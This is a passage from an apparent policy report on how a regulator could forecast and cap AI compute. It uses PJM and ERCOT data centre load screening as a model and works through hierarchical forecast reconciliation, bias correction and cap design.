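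In other fields, neither forecasting a total directly nor adding up forecasts of its parts has proved better in general. *A Multi-Phase Approach for Product Hierarchy Forecasting in Supply Chain Management* (2020) describes the evidence as mixed. *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (2016) notes that adding up the parts works well when the data on them are good, but can give a poor total when many of the data are missing or noisy. Data on AI developers are currently both incomplete and noisy, so a regulator without the power to demand reports should trust the direct forecast of the total more. If it gains that power, adding up the developers' forecasts could become the better approach.

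Shared shocks can eliminate the advantage of forecasting the total. In early 2025, overheating in the server racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months, even after cloud companies had received them. Developers that depended on the new chips were all late, so their errors added up instead of cancelling. The delays didn't show in the sales figures, because Nvidia had already recorded the revenue. The sum of the developers' plans would have been too high, and so would a top-down forecast that assumed the usual installation time, even if the two agreed closely.

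## Screening plans before adding them up: what power grid operators have learned

Power grid operators already do much of what a compute regulator would have to do. They collect hundreds of data centre plans, decide which ones to believe, and compare the sum of those with an outside estimate of the total. They also publish much of their method and calculations, which makes theirs the best-documented case of officials checking AI plans against a top-down figure.

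A grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance across a region. The largest in the United States, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. PJM needs a forecast years ahead because it pays power stations to be available, usually about three years in advance, and because transmission lines take a long time to build. A forecast that is too low can make the power supply less reliable, and one that is too high can lead to unnecessary spending and higher bills (Altoona Mirror, *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly*, 2026).

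PJM rarely deals directly with the data centre companies. It relies on local utilities, which collect requests from their customers and pass on the ones they consider likely. PJM asks the utilities for these figures every July, questions them in September, shows its preliminary adjustments in November and publishes the forecast in January.

### Requests larger than the national forecast

For PJM's 2026 forecast, the utilities' requests for 2030 added up to 60,117 megawatts, almost all of it for data centres. PJM's previous forecast had included 32,795 megawatts for that year. The comparison comes from *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter in which the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, asked PJM's board to intervene.

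The letter compares the requests with US Energy Department estimates that data centre demand would grow by about 50 gigawatts nationwide by 2030, including about 15 gigawatts in PJM's area. The utilities there were therefore asking for more than the department expected in the whole country.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the utilities, because their figures probably include data centres that are already running. Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, explains that PJM removes existing data centre demand from its historical records before it adds the accepted total. Existing data centres drew about 8 gigawatts in July 2025, and without them the requests still imply growth of about 52 gigawatts.

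The second check is whether companies could pay for the planned data centres. A data centre of one gigawatt costs about $30 billion to build, so the 32 gigawatts that utilities requested for 2028 would cost close to $1 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI were on course to spend $325 billion on data centres in the whole US in 2025. PJM's area has about a fifth of the country's population, and the office called investment on that scale there inconceivable.

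This argument has weakened in a year. Spread over three years, the cost is about $320 billion a year, nearly everything those companies were spending nationwide. But Goldman Sachs projects about $750 billion of such spending in 2026. The requests in PJM would take 43 percent of that, and some of the money will go abroad, so the requests for 2028 still look too high. They are no longer inconceivable, though, especially as PJM estimates that it has about 40 percent of the country's data centres, twice its share of the population. A regulator that uses capital cost to test plans for 2028 should compare them with expected spending in the years before 2028, because last year's spending will be out of date.

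### How PJM screened the requests

PJM had accepted earlier requests with less scrutiny. In 2025 it introduced a set of rules, which Mooney's *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) sets out:

1. PJM called a project firm if the customer had made a binding commitment to build it and use the power, or if the utility had committed itself to building the connection. It called every other project non-firm.
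2. It counted only 70 percent of the capacity that a data centre had requested, unless the utility had evidence for a different share.
3. It assumed that a data centre takes at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand.
4. It set non-firm projects to zero before 2030 and halved them from 2030 onwards.
5. It reduced the remaining non-firm projects further, until the total fitted national projections.

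A project in Pittsburgh shows the arithmetic. The local utility, Duquesne Light, asked PJM to include one data centre that would reach 250 megawatts in 2030. It had no firm contract, so PJM calculated:

**250 megawatts × 70% × 50% = 87.5 megawatts**

PJM's forecast includes 46 megawatts for this project in 2030, 75 in 2031 and 87 from 2032. Because of the longer ramp, the project reaches its full amount two years later than the utility expected. For Met-Ed, another Pennsylvania utility, the same two reductions alone would have cut a single 1,000-megawatt project to 350 megawatts. PJM's figure levels off at 234, so the national scaling apparently removed another third.

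The Pittsburgh data centre will probably use about 175 megawatts if it opens and nothing if it doesn't. The halved figure, 87 megawatts, only makes sense as part of a sum over many projects, where PJM can hope that about half will open. A regulator that copied the method could use the discounted figures to forecast the sector, but not to judge whether a particular developer will exceed its limit.

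For the last step, PJM compared projections from several consultancies and other public sources, and concluded that they supported data centre growth of up to about 30 gigawatts in its area between 2025 and 2030, twice the Energy Department's figure. PJM arrived at the higher number partly because utilities had reported so many firm contracts, which it took as a sign that its share of the country's data centres might rise. That inference is reasonable, but it meant that PJM's top-down total depended partly on the plans it was supposed to test.

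PJM also made exceptions for the two utilities that contribute most to the growth. American Electric Power (AEP) had already cut its non-firm requests by more than half, so PJM accepted them without halving them again. Dominion, which serves much of Virginia, had signed contracts for at least as much demand as it forecast, so PJM treated its whole forecast as firm. Both decisions are defensible, but they meant that the standard discount had little effect on the largest forecasts in the total.

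The utilities screen projects extensively before submitting them to PJM, and their standards differ. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026) found no consistent method among them. Duquesne Light had applications for more than 3,000 megawatts and submitted only the most advanced project. Exelon, which owns several utilities, left out about 45 of the 65 gigawatts its customers had requested. FirstEnergy gives each project points for criteria such as owning the land, and submits those that score at least five. It also assumes that data centres use 90 percent of their capacity, while PPL assumes 80 percent and Exelon 70. A megawatt in a FirstEnergy request is therefore not equivalent to one in an Exelon request, and adding them without correcting for this gives a total with no clear meaning.

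After all five steps, PJM accepted about 34 of the 60 gigawatts for 2030, a cut of 43 percent, according to Modo Energy's *Data centers define PJM's 2046 load forecast*. If the 34 gigawatts include the 8 already in use, growth would be about 26 gigawatts, which is below PJM's ceiling of 30. The cut was deeper in Pennsylvania, where PJM reduced requests from 15,619 megawatts to 6,123.

### The forecast and its record so far

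PJM (2026) published the result on 14 January. It expects summer peak demand to reach 222,106 megawatts in 2036, 65,733 more than in 2026. Nearly all the near-term growth comes from data centres. Modo Energy calculates that large loads add 35.1 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, while total demand grows by 34.6, so demand would fall slightly without them.

The new forecast is lower than the previous year's through 2032. PJM cut its figure for the summer of 2028 by 4,414 megawatts, or 2.6 percent, partly because of the new rules and partly because it expected fewer electric cars and a weaker economy. But its forecast for 2040 is about 18,600 megawatts higher than before, even though the screening reduces non-firm projects in the later years too. PJM has hardly any specific projects to screen that far ahead, so it extrapolates from national trends.

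The only test of accuracy so far covers a single summer. PJM (2026) compared its January 2025 forecast with the data centre demand that utilities measured that July in the four areas with usable data.

| Area | Forecast for July 2025 (megawatts) | Measured (megawatts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 | 623 | +14% |
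| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

Demand was higher than PJM had forecast, and almost all of the error came from Dominion, the area with the longest experience of data centres. This was an easy test, because the forecast was only six months old and most of the buildings were already running. The forecast also predates the new screening rules. Boyd (2026) adds in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include some customers other than data centres. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 will be, and the Pennsylvania commission considers the record too short to judge even the firm projects. Still, the result shows that forecasts can be too low, even though the common worry is that they are too high.

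### Finding duplicate requests

A company that wants one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. Each utility then has an application from a real customer, but at most one of the data centres will open. This differs from counting a rented chip twice, because the duplicate data centres are never built, so no inspection could find them.

PJM's 2025 rules had no direct check for duplicate requests. *Manual 19 Revisions for Load Forecast Adjustments* (Gledhill, 2026) proposed one in February. Utilities would have to ask every customer without a firm contract whether it has made the same request elsewhere, inside or outside PJM's area. If a utility reported that a request may be a duplicate but couldn't give the number of sites and megawatts or explain further, PJM would remove the request from the forecast. The proposal would also tighten the definition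 of a firm project to require both a contract and a meaningful financial commitment, such as collateral or a large investment in infrastructure.

The duplicate check relies on customers to answer truthfully, but a company that admits to a duplicate risks losing its place in one utility's plans. The utility only has to report what it knows. State regulators can compare contracts directly, and the Pennsylvania commission did so and found no double counting among firm projects in the state. This evidence is useful but limited, because firm projects are the least likely to be duplicates and a company could still have applied in Ohio or Virginia.

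PJM is using the new rules for the first time in its 2027 forecast. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), 12 utilities presented their requests on 29 September, after asking their customers about duplicates and giving state regulators a chance to comment. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to assess data centre growth separately, which could make its total more independent than the one it assembled in 2025. It will publish the forecast in January 2027.

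### Texas: a forecast four times the record

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, produced two figures for peak demand in 2032. Its base forecast was 111,318 megawatts. Adding the data centres and other large loads that transmission companies had reported, before screening them, more than tripled the figure, to 367,790 megawatts. The highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is a little over 90,000 megawatts.

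ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in April 2026 that he expected less growth than the larger forecast predicted (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, had already begun to make speculative requests harder to make. Applicants have to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They also have to disclose duplicate requests, but only those elsewhere in Texas, so a company that has applied in both Texas and Ohio does not have to disclose the Ohio request.

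On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting for a grid connection. The same day, ERCOT paused its first joint study of large projects and its approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reports that officials warned the pause could also affect the next long-term forecast.

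In September ERCOT sorted the projects for the joint study into three groups, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes.

| Group | Projects | Gigawatts | Share of gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier, conditional) | 204 | 66.4 | 13% |
| To be studied | 158 | 127.9 | 26% |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 | 61% |

Only 13 percent of the requested power reached the top tier. Even that would raise ERCOT's record peak demand by almost three-quarters, so the sorting removed the most speculative projects but didn't produce a believable forecast. The three groups contain 735 projects with 496.5 gigawatts, while in August ERCOT's whole queue reportedly held more than 1,800 projects with about 474 gigawatts, probably because the two counts use different dates or rules for what to include.

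KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects had answered the audit's questionnaire of more than 250 questions by 3 December. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission on 17 December. One of its two reports should establish which projects remain eligible for the joint study. That report will provide the first real measure of how much of the Texas queue passes a check of individual projects.

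### What a wrong forecast costs

PJM's forecast affects bills before new data centres open. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and it buys more if it expects more demand. The price for most of its area rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year.

Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, blames data centres for much of the increase. It estimates that forecast data centre demand has added $29.4 billion to the cost of four years of capacity, or 46 percent of the total (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms* (Hall, 2026) reports that the next auction could add another $5 to $10 billion.

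Many of the data centres in the forecast will open and need the power, so the $29.4 billion is not a measure of waste. But other customers already share the cost, and they will have paid for unneeded capacity if the data centres don't open. The utilities that submit the requests would lose less from an error, because they earn a regulated return on the lines they build and their customers bear most of the risk.

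The monitor and several states' consumer advocates therefore want PJM to postpone the auction due to begin on 9 December until it has removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. Its chair, Paula Conboy, argued that buying less capacity would harm reliability and that a price cap already protects customers from further increases.

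Leaving planned data centres out of a demand forecast can hide a power shortage. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires. If its forecast had left out data centres that later opened, the calculated shortage would have been smaller, with no change in the actual one. Utility Dive reports that in January PJM lowered its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 gigawatts, and the expected shortfall for that year shrank to about 2.6 gigawatts. The risk to reliability has fallen only if the lower forecast is right.

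Each of PJM's discounts can be too large. If data centres with 10 gigawatts of requested capacity use 90 percent of it, as FirstEnergy assumes, a forecast based on 70 percent will be 2 gigawatts too low. PJM also sets non-firm projects to zero before 2030, which assumes that no project without a contract in autumn 2025 will be running four years later. PJM can correct this error, because a project that signs a contract becomes firm in the next year's forecast. A regulator that screened plans only once, when it set a cap, could not make this correction.

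### What carries over to compute

Of the grid operators' tests, the test of commitment carries over best to compute. A regulator could call a plan firm if the developer has paid for the chips, or must pay for them even if it doesn't use them, and a building with enough power is due to be ready for them. Anthropic's agreement with Google would pass the payment test, because Anthropic has to pay even if it uses less compute than agreed, but a partnership for "up to" several gigawatts would not. The regulator would need evidence for both the chips and the building, since a developer with only one of them has no compute.

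Whether the sector appears to comply can depend on how the regulator treats the remaining plans. In the opening example, five developers each plan to have 2.8 million H100e, and the sector cap is 12 million. Suppose each already runs 1.8 million, has firm contracts for 0.6 million and has announced the other 0.4 million without contracting for it.

| Treatment of announced compute | Sector total (million H100e) | Compared with the cap |
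|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 14 | 2 million over |
| Count half of it | 13 | 1 million over |
| Count none of it | 12 | exactly at the cap |

Under PJM's near-term rule, the regulator would use the last figure and conclude that it need not act. But developers could still build the capacity it had discounted. If a single developer then signed a contract for its remaining 0.4 million H100e, the sector would exceed the cap. PJM wants a realistic figure to plan for, but a regulator with a cap also needs to know how far the total could rise before it can next intervene. It should keep a record of the plans it discounts and require developers to report when one becomes firm.

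A regulator can also use the ramp, because large data centres open in stages. But the 70 percent rule does not suit a cap on capacity. A grid operator can count an idle chip at less than its full demand because it draws less power, but the chip still counts as a whole H100e under the cap because its owner could use it tomorrow. If the cap were on work done over a year, the regulator would need the chips' utilisation, which differs from the share of its requested electricity that a data centre uses.

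Duplicate requests probably exist in compute as well. A developer that needs 100,000 H100e might negotiate with three cloud companies, and if each included the deal in its plans, a regulator adding up the plans would count 300,000. The regulator could adapt PJM's question to customers by asking cloud companies who they expect to rent their uncommitted chips to, and asking developers which cloud companies they expect to rent from. Comparing the answers would prevent either side from hiding a duplicate on its own.

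If its cap covers the whole world, a compute regulator would have a better outside total than PJM. It could start from the sales of a few chipmakers, while PJM had to guess its share of a national total that experts disagreed on. A national regulator would be closer to PJM's position, because developers can move a planned site across a border as easily as from Ohio to Texas. It could not use world chip sales alone to work out how much compute to expect in its own country.

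Grid records could help a regulator find the sites. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a PJM registry of customers that use 50 megawatts or more, which will list each facility's location, power supply and schedule for reaching full demand, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. But these details do not show which chips a data centre contains, who rents them or whether they are training a model. Chip type matters because the same power runs about 75 percent more H100e with GB200s than with H100s. The registry would also miss new data centres that have their own power stations and no grid connection. Kern mentions, for example, a power station that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft in Texas.

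Texas also provides some evidence on what companies will disclose. The developers of nearly all the projects in ERCOT's audit answered when it promised to publish only combined results. When ERCOT later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, including exact locations, only six had indicated by 3 December that they were open to it. ERCOT has since offered to publish only the county instead of the exact location. A compute regulator could probably collect more complete plans if it kept them confidential. If the regulator published only the total, outsiders could compare it with other totals, as the Maryland office did with the requests to PJM, but they could not check the plans for duplicates.

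## Adjusting the two forecasts until they agree

Even after a regulator has screened developers' plans, the plans and its estimate for everyone else will usually add up to a different number from its forecast of the sector total. Suppose developers A, B and C plan to have 5, 4 and 3 million H100e at the end of next year, and the regulator estimates that everyone else will have 10 million. The sum is 22 million, but the regulator's forecast from chip sales is 18 million. If the sector cap is 20 million, the first figure is over the cap and the second is under it, so the regulator has to settle on one set of forecasts in which the parts add up to the total.

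### Three ways to close the gap

The regulator could trust the sum. This is defensible if nearly every company has to report, the regulator has removed double counting, and it has no good independent total. A national regulator that doesn't know how many chips enter the country might be in that position. Trusting the sum would be a poor choice in the example, because 10 million of the 22 million is the regulator's guess about companies that filed no plan.

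The regulator could instead trust the total of 18 million and divide it by past shares. If A and B each had 20 percent of the sector's compute last year, C had 10 percent and everyone else had 50 percent, their forecasts would be 3.6, 3.6, 1.8 and 9 million. This is reasonable when the sales data are good, the developers' reports are poor and shares hardly change. PJM did something similar when it scaled down uncertain projects until they fitted national projections. But under this method A's plan has no effect on A's forecast, so the regulator would keep underestimating a developer whose share is rising. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) proves that no fixed set of shares can guarantee forecasts that are right on average, even if the original forecasts were.

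The third choice is to use both forecasts and adjust all the figures until they add up, which forecasters call reconciliation. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, trace the idea to the economist Richard Stone, who worked in the 1940s on the precision of the figures that make up national accounts. They point out that nobody learns the true values in national accounts, whereas a forecaster can later compare a forecast with the outcome. A compute regulator would be in between, because it would see next year's chip sales but, without inspections, might never learn exactly how much compute each developer had.

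### The formula and a worked example

Hyndman and colleagues start with a separate forecast for the total and for each part. A *summing matrix*, S, records which parts belong to which total. In the example it has five rows and four columns:

| | A | B | C | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

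Multiplying S by the four parts gives a list of five figures that must add up, because the first row computes the total from the others. A regulator could add rows for countries, cloud companies or types of chip. All three ways of closing the gap then fit one formula:

**reconciled forecasts = S × P × original forecasts**

The matrix P turns the five original forecasts into four figures, one for each part, and S adds them up. The regulator can choose a P that discards the forecast of the total if it trusts the sum of the parts, or one that discards the forecasts for the parts and multiplies the total by each part's share if it trusts the total.

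To combine the two, it needs a P that uses all five forecasts. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, derived the one that minimises the expected squared errors of all the forecasts together:

**P = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹**

Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and the exponent −1 marks an inverse, the matrix equivalent of a reciprocal. W contains the variance of each forecast's error and the covariances, which measure how much the errors vary together. Because the formula uses the inverse of W, a forecast with a large error variance gets little weight.

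With a single total and independent errors, the regulator can do the calculation by hand:

**adjustment = gap × the forecast's error variance ÷ sum of all the error variances**

Suppose the error variances are 1 for A, 1 for B, 0.5 for C, 4 for everyone else and 1 for the total. They add up to 7.5. The gap is 4 million, so A's forecast falls by 4 × 1 ÷ 7.5, or 0.53 million. The other parts also fall in proportion to their error variances, and the total rises by 0.53 million, which closes the gap.

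| | Original (million H100e) | Error variance | Adjustment | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | −0.53 | 4.47 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −0.53 | 3.47 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | −0.27 | 2.73 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 4 | −2.13 | 7.87 |
| Total | 18 | 1 | +0.53 | 18.53 |

Before rounding, the four parts sum to exactly 18.53 million. The forecast for everyone else absorbs more than half of the gap because it was the least certain. Its standard deviation is 2 million, so being 2.13 million too high would be an error of about one standard deviation. The same error in C's forecast would be about three standard deviations, since C's is only about 0.7 million. The formula divides the gap so that the implied errors are, taken together, as likely as possible.

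The total moves little because the sum of the four parts has an error variance of 6.5, compared with 1 for the forecast from chip sales. The adjusted total is a weighted average, with 87 percent of the weight on the chip-sales forecast of 18 million and 13 percent on the parts' sum of 22 million.

If the variances are right, reconciliation also makes every forecast more certain. The error variance falls from 4 to 1.87 for everyone else but only from 1 to 0.87 for A, so the regulator learns most about the companies whose original forecast was least certain. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* describes the same pattern in practice, with the largest improvements where the original forecasts were poor, though some of the other forecasts can get worse.

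### Choosing the weights

When a new regulator has no record of past forecasts from which to estimate the variances, Hyndman and colleagues' method gives all five forecasts equal weight. Each is adjusted by a fifth of the gap, or 0.8 million, and the total becomes 18.8 million. This ignores the size of the developers. If C planned only 0.5 million and the regulator forecast 12.5 million for everyone else, C would still lose 0.8 million, which would leave it with a forecast of −0.3 million.

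Equal weights do have the advantage of never increasing the total squared error across all the forecasts, as Wickramasuriya (2021) shows in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*. Weights based on the true variances do better on average, but they can make the forecasts worse in a particular year.

"Equal weights" can also mean giving the same weight to the total and to the sum of the parts. *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components* (Cobb, 2017) introduces a method that does this when the regulator considers all the forecasts equally reliable. In the example, it gives a total of 20 million and cuts every part by 9 percent. On economic data from France, Germany and the United Kingdom, the method forecast the total as accurately as comparable averaging methods did, and it forecast the parts at least as accurately as the best single models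 did.

The variances can decide whether the sector appears to comply. If the forecast from chip sales had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the reconciled total would be 19.52 million instead of 18.53 million. Under a cap of 19 million, the regulator would reach opposite conclusions from the same plans and sales data. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation (2020)* distinguishes between weights estimated from data and weights set by a chosen mathematical rule. A regulator in its first years would mostly have the second kind, so it should calculate the total with several sets of weights and report the range.

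It should also account for correlated errors. If A and B are waiting for the same new chip, a delay would affect both. If their errors had a covariance of 0.5 (a correlation of 0.5, since both variances are 1), each developer's forecast would change by 0.71 million instead of 0.53 million to help close the gap.

Some figures may be too reliable to adjust. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts (2022)* gives a method for holding chosen forecasts fixed and tests it on sales data from a large Chinese online retailer. If C's 3 million H100e were already installed and inspectors had counted them, the regulator could keep that figure and share the gap among the others. Everyone else's forecasts would then fall by 2.29 million, and the total would be 18.57 million. But the regulator can't hold every part and the total fixed when the parts don't add up to the total, because nothing would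 be left to adjust.

### Whether direct or summed forecasts are more accurate

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its parts. Hyndman and colleagues list studies of company earnings, telephone demand and economic growth in 18 countries in which the sum was more accurate. In their own simulations and a test on Australian tourism, combining the forecasts was more accurate on average than either approach alone.

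Sudden changes are easier to detect in one developer's compute than in the total, which is a good reason to keep forecasting each developer separately. Suppose that the compute of each of ten developers usually varies by about 0.1 million H100e around its trend, independently of the others. The total then varies by about 0.32 million. If a new contract permanently adds 0.3 million to one developer's compute, the increase is three times that developer's normal variation but within the normal variation of the total.

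*Forecasting an Aggregate in the Presence of Structural Breaks in the Disaggregates* (Larson, 2015) shows that adding up forecasts of the parts can work better than forecasting the total directly after moderate shifts. After very small or very large shifts, the two approaches detect the change about equally well. Larson's forecasts of US oil reserves fit this pattern: the sum was preferable in turbulent periods and somewhat less efficient in calm ones. But when one developer takes over another's chips, total compute doesn't change, so a regulator that noticed the first developer's gain and missed the other's loss would make its sum less accurate.

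In the experiments by Kremer and colleagues, people forecast by judgement, and the better approach depended on whether demand for two products moved together. The first study divided 597 students into four groups. In one group, each person forecast demand for both products. In another, each person forecast demand for a single product, and the researchers paired the results at random. A third group forecast demand for both products and saw the total their forecasts implied, and a fourth forecast only the total.

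When demand for the two products moved together, the paired forecasts had an average error of 112 units, compared with 120 when one person forecast both. Two people's mistakes partly cancelled, whereas one person tended to err in the same direction on both products. A regulator could get a similar benefit by assigning developers to different analysts. This wouldn't always help, because the paired forecasts were the worst of all when demand moved in opposite directions, although the researchers tested that case on fewer datasets.

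The second study tested whether people use one product's figures to interpret the other's. In one version, lasting changes moved the two products in opposite directions, while temporary shocks moved them together. AI developers could be in a similar position if they compete for the same chips for years and a faulty server design delays all of them for a few months.

Most changes in the total were then temporary, so an ideal forecaster would have corrected the next forecast by only 15 percent of the last error. Students who forecast the total corrected by 42 percent, while those who forecast the products corrected by 63 to 71 percent because they ignored the other product. The direct forecasts had an average error of 86 units, compared with 92 to 96 for the sums of the product forecasts. Twenty-three professional forecasters from a large American company showed the same weakness, even though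 they could also see a statistical forecast. Their average errors were 84 for direct forecasts and 95 for sums.

These experiments used two invented products and forecasts one period ahead, so they can't show how large the effect would be for compute a year or more ahead. But they suggest that a regulator should forecast the total before its analysts add up the plans, and not rely on the analysts to notice how one developer's plan affects another's.

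### Whether companies' own plans are consistent

Even after reconciliation makes developers' plans consistent with one another, a single company's plan may be internally inconsistent. Giustinelli and Rossi (2025), in *The Coherence Side of Rationality*, studied forecasts that chief financial officers of large and mid-sized American companies gave in 72 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2018. The officers forecast growth in sales, capital spending, employment and other items at the same time, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the companies' later accounts.

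More than 80 percent of the forecasts closely matched one of five rules of thumb from business textbooks. Among these, 41 percent matched a rule under which every item grows as fast as sales, and another 6 percent matched one that extends each item's own past growth. Giustinelli and Rossi consider both rules inconsistent. A company must replace old equipment as well as expand, so its capital spending usually has to grow faster than sales, and forecasts of capital spending based on these rules are too low. The finance chiefs predicted sales fairly well but capital spending much less well.

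For compute, capital spending matters more than sales. A developer that uses such a rule could unintentionally understate its future compute, the opposite of the exaggeration in announcements to investors. This evidence is indirect, because the surveys ended before the AI boom, usually only 5 to 8 percent of those asked responded, and the researchers inferred the rules from the answers.

A regulator can still apply the basic check by asking for revenue, spending, chips and electricity on the same form. For example, at Patel's rental price of $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt, renting 5 gigawatts for a full year costs about $50 to $65 billion. If a developer plans to rent that much but has a compute budget of $30 billion for the year, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the regulator can ask about it before any reconciliation.

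### Correcting for bias first

The formula assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average. The 2019 method relies on a version of this assumption that Nguyen and colleagues call "a very strong requirement". That version implies that each forecast already uses all the relevant information in the history of every part. Developers' plans would rarely meet that standard, since developer A doesn't know what developer B has ordered.

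If developers overstate their plans, the reconciled estimate for companies that filed no plan will be too low. Suppose past plans show that A, B and C usually end up with 90 percent of what they announce. The regulator should then start with 4.5, 3.6 and 2.7 million H100e instead of 5, 4 and 3 million. This correction shrinks the gap between the two forecasts from 4 million to 2.8 million and raises the reconciled estimate for everyone else by 0.64 million, from 7.87 million to 8.51 million.

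Wickramasuriya describes research that also favours correcting the forecasts before reconciling them. In that research, reconciliation reduced the damage from faulty corrections. Nguyen and colleagues propose learning the corrections and the weights together, by regressing past outcomes on all the past forecasts. That would suit a regulator with a long record. A regulator with only three annual plans from each developer could estimate little more than an average bias, and even that estimate would be unreliable if a new rule had just changed the developers' reasons to exaggerate.

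### Deciding whom to question

The formula cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a false report. Suppose A knows that it will have only 3 million H100e but reports 5 million. Reconciliation lowers A's figure to 4.47 million, which is still far too high, and also lowers the figures for B and C, which reported honestly. The result would be the same if A had made an honest mistake, or if A's plan were right and the regulator had underestimated chip sales. The regulator can therefore use the adjusted figure as a planning estimate, but it would need evidence of which chips A had and used to prove that A's report was false.

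A developer could also reduce its adjustment by overstating its certainty. If the regulator accepted A's claim that its error variance was 0.1 instead of 1, A would lose only 0.06 million H100e and the other developers would absorb more of the reduction. The regulator should therefore set the variances itself, by comparing past plans with outcomes.

The regulator can at least use the gap to judge whether an investigation is worthwhile. In the example, the gap's variance is 7.5, so its standard deviation is 2.74 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 4 million or more in either direction would occur about one time in seven even without a false report or hidden bias. A gap of 8 million or more would occur less than one time in 250, and the regulator would have good reason to look for a false report, a missing company or a mistake of its own.

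The size of each adjustment doesn't yet show which developers to investigate. With only one total, it depends only on the gap and the variances the regulator chose, so ranking developers by adjustment would rank them by how uncertain the regulator already considered their forecasts. The largest adjustment in the example is to "everyone else", a category the regulator can't question, so the regulator should respond by improving its list of companies.

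The adjustments become informative when the regulator has a second total. Suppose one cloud company supplies all the chips that A and B use, and separately reports how many it expects to provide them in total. The regulator gives this report an error variance of 0.25 and applies the full formula.

| Reduction in the forecast (million H100e) | No supplier report | Supplier reports 9 million | Supplier reports 7 million |
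|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Everyone else | 2.13 | 2.80 | 1.55 |

If the supplier reports 9 million, which matches the two plans, the regulator has little reason to question A or B and should look at C and the companies without plans. If it reports 7 million, the regulator should question A, B and the supplier first, and would need separate figures for A and B to tell which of them caused the difference. The supplier's report also has to be independent, because if the cloud company had copied its customers' plans, the figures would match even if the plans were wrong.

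The regulator's staff should go through the largest adjustments themselves instead of leaving the formula to spread them out. Statistical offices have had automatic methods for balancing national accounts for decades, but these methods have had little effect on how the offices produce the accounts. Cobb cites research that attributes this mainly to staff finding errors in the underlying data while they reconcile the figures by hand.

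## Setting a cap and dividing it among developers

Once the forecasts for individual developers agree with the forecast for the whole sector, the regulator can decide how much compute to allow and how to divide it. It first has to choose what the cap will limit, because each option needs a different forecast.

### What to cap

To set a cap on total capacity, like the one in the opening example, a regulator needs the full sector forecast. The regulator can count chips to check whether the sector stayed under the cap, but the cap also restricts uses that may not worry anyone, such as answering customers' questions with an old model.

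If the cap applies to training compute, the regulator also has to forecast the chips' utilisation and the share of them used for training. At 40 percent utilisation, 12 million H100e perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. If the share that goes to training released models falls from 40 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2027, as Kumar and Manning assumed, the training total drops from 6.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This forecast also goes out of date quickly, because developers can reassign their chips.

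The regulator could instead limit the share of each developer's compute that goes into making models more capable. It would then not need a sector forecast, but it would need to know each developer's total compute and how the developer used its chips, which it can only establish afterwards.

These limits can be combined. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies spend on research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs in case companies evade the other two. A tax is easier to set than a cap when forecasts are poor, because the regulator doesn't have to choose a quantity. But the regulator can't be sure how much compute developers will buy at the taxed price.

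### Cutting every plan by the same percentage

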